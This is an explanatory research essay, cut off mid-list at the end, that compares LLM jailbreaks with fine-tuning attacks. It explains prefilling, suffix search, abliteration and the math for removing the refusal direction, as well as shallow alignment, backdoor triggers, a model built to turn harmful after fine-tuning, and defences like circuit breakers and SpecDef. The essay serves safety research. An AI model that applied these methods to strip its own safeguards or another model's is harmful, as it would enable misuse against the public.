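# Are resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to fine-tuning attacks the same property?

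## Two ways to attack a model's safeguards, and what "same property" could mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore add safeguards, so an ordinary chatbot will normally refuse to help with a chemical weapon. An attacker can try to get past that refusal in two broad ways. One is jailbreaking, which means changing the words that go into the model until it answers. The other is to change the model itself, most often through a fine-tuning attack, which trains it a little further on chosen examples. Both can produce the same harmful answer. Whether resistance to one is the same property as resistance to the other depends partly on evidence and partly on what "same property" means.

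### What each attack changes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a string of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around it draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the calculation in essence like this, with M standing for the model:

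P_M (next token | request, answer so far)

The prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the user's request and, in most products, standing instructions from the company that runs the service. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside M, usually billions of them, that training has adjusted and that stay the same from one conversation to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the prompt, layer by layer, to produce the next token, so they are different for every prompt.

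An input-space attack, or jailbreak, changes only the text given to a fixed model. The text may wrap the request in a story, translate it into a language that safety training hardly covered, or include a string of characters that a search program found. A weight-space attack changes the model's weights. In the most common form, a fine-tuning attack, the attacker collects example requests with answers and trains the model further to make those answers more likely. The attacker can adjust every weight or use LoRA, which takes less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A latent-space attack changes the activations while the model runs, without changing the text or the weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for attacks on either weights or activations.

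Two papers made both routes widely known. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for prompt suffixes that broke the safeguards of smaller open models. The same suffixes also drew objectionable answers from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened safety training, though less.

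Both attacks have the same mathematical goal, which is to raise the probability of a compliant answer. The suffix search does this by trying out tokens in the prompt, and fine-tuning does it by adjusting weights. Because these search spaces are very different, the shared goal doesn't establish that the attacks exploit the same underlying weakness.

### Two border cases

Prefilling fits awkwardly into this scheme. The attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Struppek and colleagues explain that safety training often makes a refusal very probable right after a harmful request, and that a cooperative opening makes it much less probable. Prefilling changes only the "answer so far" in the expression above, not the request or M, so it is an input-space attack in terms of what it alters. But it requires the ability to write in the model's turn,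 which an ordinary chat window doesn't give the user. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can do it freely. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its programming interface, developers can prefill an answer on some hosted models to constrain its form, while other models return an error.

Abliteration is a weight-space attack that involves no training. The attacker edits the weights directly to remove the internal direction associated with refusing. A similar operation works on activations at run time, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for tampering, mentions it among attacks on a model's internal representations. Che and colleagues also include pruning, a compression technique that deletes some of the weights. Resistance to weight-space attacks in general therefore requires more than resistance to fine-tuning, and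 a defence that survives further training may still fail against a direct edit to the weights.

### Kinds of safeguard

The obstacles an attacker faces depend on how the developer protected the model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) describes refusal training as the primary safeguard against misuse.

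The alternative is to remove the dangerous capability. Unlearning uses additional training to try to remove a body of knowledge from a finished model. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because a jailbroken model may be willing to help but no longer know how. This works only if the knowledge is gone, and the additional training may have only hidden it. Data filtering instead leaves dangerous material out of the original training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. An attacker who fine-tunes such a model has to teach it the missing material rather than unlock knowledge it already has. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt.

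Hossain and colleagues call the two approaches refusal-based and ignorance-based. Not every method fits neatly into one category. Circuit breaking, which some papers call representation rerouting, trains a model so that harmful material produces activations very unlike the original ones. This is meant to disrupt the processing needed for a harmful answer. O'Brien and colleagues use it to suppress biology knowledge, while Che and colleagues test it both as an unlearning method and as a defense against jailbreaks.

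Filters are separate programs that screen a model's incoming requests and outgoing answers and block what looks dangerous. They work for a company that keeps the weights to itself and runs the model as a service, but people who run a model locally can switch them off, as Struppek and colleagues note. A filter can make a chatbot much harder to jailbreak without changing the model's weights. A jailbreak test on a hosted chatbot therefore measures the model and its filters together, while a fine-tuning test on downloaded weights measures only the model. Comparing the two results is little help in deciding whether the model has one kind of resistance or two.

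### How researchers measure resistance

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. This rate depends heavily on what counts as fulfilling a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight kinds of jailbreak against three open models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each, and judged the answers in several ways. One of the attacks translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the answers for useful content. Part of the gap comes from answers that just translated the request back into English, which made up 31 of the 50 answers that the researchers read from one model.

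The grading instructions behind the lower figure come from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built because so many reported jailbreaks turned out to yield nothing usable. A grader model decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the formula is:

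score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88. An answer with the lowest rating on both also scores 0, so a high score requires both willingness and competence. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human raters. A grader that searched for refusal phrases overstated the success of jailbreaks by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT's average error was close to zero.

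WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, measures what a model knows. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of the truly dangerous knowledge, since a public test of that knowledge would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They are more cautious about a high score, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

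Researchers mostly use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, to see whether unlearned knowledge returns after an attack. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% without knowing any biology, by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and they also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

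The measure has to fit the safeguard. In tests by Che and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with ordinary refusal training, scores 70% on WMDP-Bio before any attack. Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so this score doesn't show that it failed. But researchers who rated the model with StrongREJECT and researchers who used WMDP-Bio could reach opposite verdicts even if they agreed on all the facts.

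### Resistant to what, and for how long

Each of these numbers depends on the attacks used as well as on the model. Che and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour testers provoke is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Testers can't try every input, because there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. "Resistant" therefore always means resistant to certain attacks within a certain attack budget, which is the number of prompts, examples or training steps the tester allows.

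Nguyen and colleagues illustrate how repeated prompting raises an attacker's chance of success. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, without the attack itself improving.

Real attempts don't always follow the formula. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 on prompt injection, a related attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. In one setting, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The formula would have predicted more than 99% within 30 attempts. Presumably some targets were much harder than others, so repeating the attack helped less than independent tries would have. Even so, the success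 rate for one attempt is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker will succeed.

Budgets for fine-tuning vary even more. Che and colleagues allowed 16 training steps and at most 128 examples. O'Brien and colleagues went up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text. Hossain and colleagues instead fixed the number of configurations, trying 40 for each pairing of model and attack and keeping the most damaging. They also cite an earlier review's observation that papers on tampering defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while independent testers put the state of the art at several hundred. A claim of resistance is nearly meaningless without a stated budget, and it deserves some suspicion if it comes only from the defence's inventors.

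Prompts and training steps have no natural common unit. Both kinds of attack can be measured in computation, and Che and colleagues found that tampering took less of it than the leading input-space attacks. But computation isn't what limits a person who has only a chat window. It therefore makes little sense to call a model equally resistant to both kinds of attack. Researchers can instead compare how a set of models, or of safety methods, ranks on resistance to each.

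### Why the model must stay capable

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities, and a model that agrees to every request but writes nonsense is no use to an attacker. Hossain and colleagues therefore count only tampered models whose score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has dropped by no more than 10% of its original value. When they removed this limit, some models looked harmful on StrongREJECT even though they had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

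Jailbreaks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, so only the quality of its answers could change. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from this one than the other jailbreaks did.

Defences need the same check. Che and colleagues score an unlearning method by taking the drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy, subtracting the loss on general tests, and dividing by the drop that would reduce the model to guessing. An ideal method scores 1 and the original model scores 0. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, withstood eight of their nine fine-tuning attacks, meaning that its WMDP-Bio accuracy rose by no more than 10 percentage points. Its unlearning score was still only 0.09, because the resulting model could barely write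 fluent text. A method that breaks the model may pass both a jailbreak test and a fine-tuning test, so a study that ignores lost ability could find that the two kinds of resistance are correlated for a reason unrelated to safety.

### Three meanings of "same property"

Saying that resistance to jailbreaks and resistance to fine-tuning are the same property may mean that they are correlated, so that the safety methods that do well against jailbreaks also do well against fine-tuning. Whether this is true can depend on which methods are compared.

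The claim may instead mean that one feature of the model causes both resistances, so that strengthening or weakening that feature would change both. The absence of dangerous knowledge is one candidate.

The claim may also be that one kind of resistance implies the other, meaning that every method that withstands the first attack also withstands the second. Unlike correlation, implication has a direction, so resistance to fine-tuning might guarantee resistance to jailbreaks without the reverse being true. A single counterexample is also enough to refute an implication, but not a correlation.

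An invented example shows how much correlation and implication can differ. Four safety methods have scores from 0 (no resistance) to 100, and 50 is the pass mark. The last two columns give two alternative sets of fine-tuning scores for the same jailbreak scores.

| Method | Jailbreak score | Fine-tuning score, case 1 | Fine-tuning score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 70 |
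| C | 45 | 55 | 30 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 30 |

In case 1, the correlation between jailbreak and fine-tuning scores is 0.95, but neither kind of resistance implies the other. Method B passes the jailbreak test and fails the fine-tuning test, and method C does the opposite. A developer who ran only one of the tests would have a good idea of the overall ranking but would misjudge two of the four methods.

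In case 2 the correlation is exactly zero, but resistance to fine-tuning still implies resistance to jailbreaks, because B, the only method that passes the fine-tuning test, also passes the jailbreak test. The reverse implication fails because method A is the best of the four against jailbreaks and the worst against fine-tuning.

Both verdicts depend on scoring choices that are easy to overlook. If the pass mark in case 1 is lowered to 40, every method that passes one test also passes the other, even though the scores are unchanged. If the scores in case 2 are reduced to pass or fail, they show a positive correlation of 0.58, although the full scores had no positive correlation. Pass marks in real studies depend on budgets and graders, so a claim that one resistance implies the other should specify the pass marks, budgets and graders used.

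A table like this can't show whether the two kinds of resistance have a common cause. The pattern in case 1 could come from a single mechanism inside the model. It could equally arise because developers who work hard on one defence tend to work hard on the other, or because heavy training damages the model in general. Conversely, a shared mechanism may produce no visible correlation if the methods being compared affect it to about the same degree. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to examine what the attacks do to the model's internal processing, or change one feature of the model and see whether both scores change.

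## The case that they are one property

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Safety training comes later, and what the base model learned about poisons or burglary is still in the weights when that training ends. If safety training hides a capability without removing it, jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks are different ways to reach it, and resistance to either one measures the same thing, which is how well the developer has hidden the capability.

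### What safety training leaves in place

Small attacks have large effects, which would be hard to explain if attackers had to teach the model the missing ability. The ten examples that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training were too few to teach it much chemistry. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model are often removing its refusals rather than adding harmful capabilities. Abliteration is clearer evidence, because the edited model answers harmful requests even though the attacker needs only the requests, not harmful answers, to make the edit.

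Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the hidden capability by removing weights from models. They scored each weight by its contribution to harmful answers, spared the weights that ordinary tasks depend on, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed only about one weight per 100,000 to 200,000. StrongREJECT harmfulness scores then fell sharply under prefilling, under a weight edit that disables refusal, and under both at once. A single change therefore made the model more resistant to both an input-space attack and a weight-space attack, which is the kind of evidence needed to show a common cause.

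The damaged models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful answers, although some of the new answers had the right form but no usable content. The recovery suggests that most of the knowledge had survived. It also means that fine-tuning can restore an ability that the tested prompts couldn't elicit, which is evidence against treating the two attacks as equivalent.

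Safety training reorganises the weights behind harmful answers, but the model can still be made to give those answers. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same operation on base models, they couldn't remove harmful answers without a larger loss of general ability. The separation between harmful answers and general ability appeared gradually over the training of OLMo 3, an open model, and became robust only once developers trained the model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones.

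### Shallow alignment

If the capability is only hidden, we still need to explain why such different attacks recover it so easily. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which it calls shallow safety alignment.

To measure it, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer to each. They then gave a base model and its safety-trained version the same request and the same opening stretch of the harmful answer, and compared the two models' predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at position k is:

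KL = Σ P_aligned(token) × log [P_aligned(token) / P_base(token)]

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. The result is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. For Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, open models from Meta and Google, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

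A refusal's opening words also strongly affect whether the rest of the answer is harmful. The Llama base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so a developer can make a model look safe just by making it begin with one.

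The probability of a harmful answer is a product, which shows how this could expose a model to both kinds of attack:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Suppose safety training cuts the probability of a cooperative first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability that the model then completes the harmful answer at 0.9. The harmful answer now has a probability of 0.0009, and the model passes ordinary tests. Prefilling supplies the first token, which raises the probability of the harmful answer to 0.9. Fine-tuning and suffix search both make the cooperative first token more likely, and suffix search usually optimizes for a cooperative opening.

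The measurements on Llama 2 7B Chat fit this account. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded 42.1% of the time, and prefilling 40 tokens raised the rate only to 57.0%. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples, the training signal was strongest at the first few tokens, and the model's predictions changed most there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

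Even harmless fine-tuning followed the pattern. Ten steps of training on dialogue summaries raised the success rate to 22.1%, and about 600 more steps added only a few percentage points. Qi and colleagues suspect that the chat model had learned to open ordinary answers with a friendly phrase, which the summaries lack. Training then makes large corrections at the early token positions, where refusals also begin.

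### What deeper training did

If shallow safety training is a common cause, deeper training should help against both kinds of attack. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on artificial answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal. The harmful opening was 1 to 100 tokens long in half of the safety examples and absent in the other half. The training data also included ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, which kept the model useful. The table gives attack success rates on the same 330 requests before and after this training.

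| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Searched suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Best of many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning towards an obedient persona | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning with a secret trigger, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% |
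| Fine-tuning on harmless summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Every row improves, as the one-property view predicts. The gains are very uneven, but comparing prefilling with harmful fine-tuning exaggerates the difference, because the new training examples closely resemble prefilling attacks. The searched suffix is a fairer comparison, since the model hadn't been trained against it. The suffix's success rate halved, while that of fine-tuning on harmful examples fell by 38%. These reductions are close enough to give the one-property view some support. Still, more than half of the requests succeeded after harmful fine-tuning, and the secret trigger worked nearly as well as before.

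In another experiment, Qi and colleagues left the original model unchanged and protected its opening tokens during fine-tuning. They added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples fell from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma. With the weak penalty at every position, the rate on Llama was 86.2%, so the extra protection of the first five tokens accounted for nearly all of the reduction. This defence is useful only to a company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because anyone who holds the weights can leave the penalty out. But the experiment is stronger evidence than the table that fine-tuning attacks work largely through the opening tokens.

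### Why training stays shallow

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write model answers by hand have no reason to write one that begins to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. After the first words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest. If it gives the right next token a probability p, the sensitivity of p to that token's score inside the model is p(1 − p), which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Later tokens then contribute almost nothing to training. The proof assumes probabilities close to 1, but the researchers measured values that settled at around 0.5, where p(1 − p)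 is largest. They reply that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, in which many wordings would do, and call the measurement a soft version of their assumption. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallowness to weaker training signals at later positions, partly because early tokens influence more predictions than later ones do.

Newer models still have this problem. Struppek and colleagues tried more than 20 prefilling strategies and found that the attack works against all major current open-weight models, though some reasoning models are vulnerable only to strategies tailored to them. Developers can extend the effect of safety training deeper into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that nearly tripled the suppression of harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 and improved resistance to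 prefilling. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model assess a request before it commits to an answer, which moves the effect of safety training from the opening words to that assessment.

Depth may not fully explain the weakness either. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could switch to a harmful answer even after a long initial refusal. They think the underlying weakness is a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction the text is currently going. This broadens the explanation for attacks that alter a partly written answer, but it doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning exploits the same tendency.

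### The refusal direction

The other proposed common cause is in the model's activations. At each layer, the activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space often corresponds to a concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a direction in each that controls refusal.

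The calculation is simple. They ran each model on harmful and on harmless requests, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This gives one candidate for each layer at each token position between the end of the request and the start of the answer. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, with little other effect. Adding it made Gemma 7B refuse to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

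To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1 and subtracted from every activation x the part that points along it:

x′ = x − r (rᵀx)

Here rᵀx is a single number, the amount of r in x. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), then rᵀx = 3 and x′ = (3.2, −2.4), which contains no r.

This is a latent-space attack, but the same result is available through the weights. A transformer, the design behind these models, keeps a running total of activations to which every layer adds its output. If W is a matrix that writes to this total, the attacker replaces it with:

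W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the new matrix produces the old output minus its component along r. Once the attacker has edited every matrix that writes to the total, none of them can add any r to it. Arditi and colleagues show that the two operations are mathematically equivalent. A model that resists one must resist the other, so resistance to this pair of attacks is one property, and no correlation is needed to establish that.

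A prompt can also suppress the direction, though less directly. Arditi and colleagues took a suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small model from Alibaba, and appended it to 128 harmful requests. The activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. They traced the effect to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the direction normally drew on the harmful request, but when the suffix was added they drew on it instead.

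That result covers only one suffix on one small model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also found that similarity to the refusal direction drops under jailbreak prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports the same effect for questions that require a single-letter answer, the format of WMDP, so even a format change that isn't meant as an attack may cause it.

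The direction doesn't account for every refusal. After the weight edit, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests on a standard test when it had no system prompt, but with only 22.6% when it had its default one, which includes safety guidelines. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter version were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen models showed no such gap. The Llama models can evidently still refuse without this direction, at least when the system prompt calls for it.

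The two proposed causes may describe one weakness at different levels. Researchers read the refusal direction from the activations just before the answer begins, so it may be what makes the first tokens a refusal. The model also seems to keep detecting harm after those tokens, but it doesn't act on it. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a test that inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn can separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer.

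Xie and colleagues built a defence on both ideas. During training, they removed the refusal direction at random layers and tokens, started some answers with harmful text, and taught the model to refuse anyway. Attack success rates fell by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, including some that the training hadn't covered. This shows that protection can carry over between attacks on the text and attacks on the activations. The researchers explicitly left out fine-tuning attacks, so the result isn't evidence about those.

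### When refusal has several directions

Later work has undermined the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions in which any direction can switch refusal off. They also found directions that are independent in the strict sense that removing one barely changes how strongly the activations express another. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these together worked better than removing any one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original averaged direction.

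Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. They tested the effect of removing a direction on a mixed set of harmful requests that the models had refused. Removing just one kind's direction overturned fewer than 20% of the refusals in 26 of 33 combinations of model and direction. But removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds overturned between 69.5% and 87.1%, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that the different kinds of refusal share, alongside many features specific to one kind.

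These results rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which every attack disables the same mechanism. If refusal depends on several independent mechanisms, a jailbreak may disable one and a fine-tuning attack another, and a defence may strengthen only some of them. A weaker version still holds, in which resistance to the two kinds of attack should be closely related, though not identical, because the mechanisms overlap and prompts can affect more than the original direction. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions, and these jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did.

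### What the view predicts

If both attacks work by recovering knowledge that a safety method has hidden poorly, resistance to one should correlate strongly with resistance to the other across safety methods, including those designed against only one attack. Methods that remove knowledge should increase both kinds of resistance, because they leave less for either attack to recover. The correlation should also hold among models that have kept their general abilities, since models too damaged to give useful answers would resist both attacks anyway.

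If the two kinds of resistance are one property, jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks should also affect the model's internals in the same way. Both should weaken the refusal direction or its shared core, shift the first few output tokens, and leave the underlying knowledge intact. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that different weight-space attacks can make models equally harmful while changing their internals in different ways, which gives some reason to doubt this prediction.

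Finally, if they are one property, a defence against one attack should also help against the other. The deeper training by Qi and colleagues partly carried over in this way. Kuo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to stay safe even after an attacker removes the refusal direction. This lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but the success rate of fine-tuning barely changed, from 76.6% to 76.8%. Both are weight-space attacks, so the result doesn't compare jailbreaks with fine-tuning. But if fine-tuning worked mainly by suppressing the refusal direction, this defence should have made it less successful.

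## The case that they are two properties

A jailbreak is an input that makes an existing model give a harmful answer, whereas a fine-tuning attack trains the model into a different one. Resistance to jailbreaks therefore depends on how a single model behaves across all inputs, while resistance to fine-tuning depends on how much training it takes to make that model harmful. A model could refuse every harmful prompt anyone has written and still stop refusing any of them after ten training steps.

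### Same answers, different resistance to training

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, distinguish inference-time safety from training-time safety. Inference-time safety is how safely the released model behaves. Training-time safety is the number of training steps an attacker needs to make it harmful without degrading its original performance. Fine-tuning relies on gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that most reduces a measure of error called the loss. For its plainest form, they give a worst-case estimate:

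steps = (L × D / ε)²

D is the distance from the starting weights to the weights where the attacker's training would settle, and ε sets how close to settling the training must get. L is the curvature of the loss, or how abruptly its slope can change as the weights move. When curvature is high, the attacker has to take small steps because large ones overshoot. Doubling L quadruples the estimate. Pretrained weights are already close to good weights for most tasks, so D is small and hard to increase. Rosati and colleagues therefore focus on L.

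A developer can raise L without changing any of a model's answers. Suppose a model has three weights, a, b and c, and computes a × b × x + c × z from the inputs x and z. Its output is the same for all inputs whether a = b = 1 or a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. An attacker who wants to change only c trains it on two examples, one with x = 1 and z = 0 and the other with x = 0 and z = 1, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, has to stay below 2 / (a² + b²), or any small error in a × b will grow. That limit is 1 when a = b = 1 and about 0.000002 when a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. Each step multiplies the error in c by (1 − learning rate), so with the learning rate at half its limit, halving that error takes one step in the first case and about 690,000 in the second.

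Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, applies this idea to full-sized models. It scales up the largest components of a few weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the scaling. This changed scores on general tests by no more than about one percentage point. Without SpecDef, ordinary fine-tuning restored biology knowledge to an unlearned version of Llama 3.1 8B within about 120 steps. With those components scaled by 10,000, the same training broke the model at every learning rate tested. But the altered model still computes the same function as the original, so any prompt or prefilled answer that jailbreaks one version also jailbreaks the other.

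SpecDef offers little protection against an expert. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands the alteration can restore fast training with resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. But the example holds even though SpecDef can be broken, because two models that are indistinguishable by any jailbreak test still respond very differently to ordinary fine-tuning.

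A model can also look safe and become dangerous once it is fine-tuned. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built a small Llama model that looked as safe as the original, with an attack success rate of 3.1% compared with the original's 4.4%. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, its rate rose to between 55.5% and 94.7%, while the original's rose to between 11.0% and 42.7%.

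In both cases, researchers deliberately built a model whose behaviour poorly predicts its resistance to training. This proves that good behaviour on prompts doesn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning. How often a model has one without the other in practice depends on what ordinary safety methods optimise.

### The two objectives

Let H(θ, a) be the average harmfulness of a model's answers when its weights are θ and an attacker makes a change a to its input or activations. H(θ) is the same average without any such change. Let t be an attacker's training procedure, which takes the weights θ and produces new weights t(θ). The developer then faces two different problems:

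Attacks on a fixed model: choose θ to minimise max over a of H(θ, a)

Retraining attacks: choose θ to minimise max over t of H(t(θ))

Each maximum covers the attacks that fit within some budget, and the model also has to stay useful.

To resist jailbreaks, the developer has to keep harm low for every input at the released weights, θ, whereas resisting fine-tuning attacks means keeping it low at weights that only the attacker will produce. An attacker may also choose to do nothing, so the maximum harm under each kind of attack is at least H(θ), the harm the released model does when given plain requests. A model that gives harmful answers to plain requests therefore fails both tests. Once H(θ) is low, though, a low maximum under one kind of attack does not guarantee a low maximum under the other.

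Nobody can compute either maximum exactly, so developers substitute something they can compute, and the substitute usually covers only one kind of attacker.

### How developers defend a fixed model

In adversarial training, the developer searches for successful jailbreaks, as a substitute for finding the worst case over all prompts, and trains the model to refuse them. The search is slow, and the model often remains vulnerable to attacks that the search didn't produce. Circuit breaking avoids the search by disrupting the activations behind harmful answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that these activations don't depend on which attack elicited the answer, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate the attack.

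The training uses a harmful collection of text and an ordinary one. The ordinary collection contains everyday conversations and, for models that already refuse well, examples of refusals. In the harmful collection, Zou and colleagues keep the harmful answers but remove the requests that led to them, because a request could trigger a refusal and hide the activations they want to disrupt. They freeze the original model for comparison and train a small set of added LoRA weights. At chosen layers, they compare the new activations, h_new, with the original ones, h_old:

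rerouting loss (harmful text) = max(0, cosine similarity of h_new and h_old)

retain loss (ordinary text) = length of (h_new − h_old)

The rerouting loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, which should make them useless for continuing the harmful answer. Taking the maximum with 0 removes any reward for pushing them further, towards the opposite direction. The retain loss keeps the processing of ordinary text close to what it was. At step s out of S, the total loss is:

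α(1 − s/2S) × rerouting loss + α(s/2S) × retain loss

Here α sets the overall strength. Training begins with the rerouting loss alone and ends with both losses weighted equally. When Zou and colleagues prefilled a harmful answer in a Llama 3 8B model trained with circuit breakers, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's, starting at layer 10. This happened while the model was still processing the prefilled words.

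Latent adversarial training keeps the search but moves it from text to activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat the model as two functions. The function f turns a prompt x into activations at some layer, and g turns those activations into an answer. Training then alternates between an attack and a defence:

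1. With the weights fixed, find a change δ to the activations, no larger than a set limit, that makes g(f(x) + δ) as likely as possible to produce a harmful answer.
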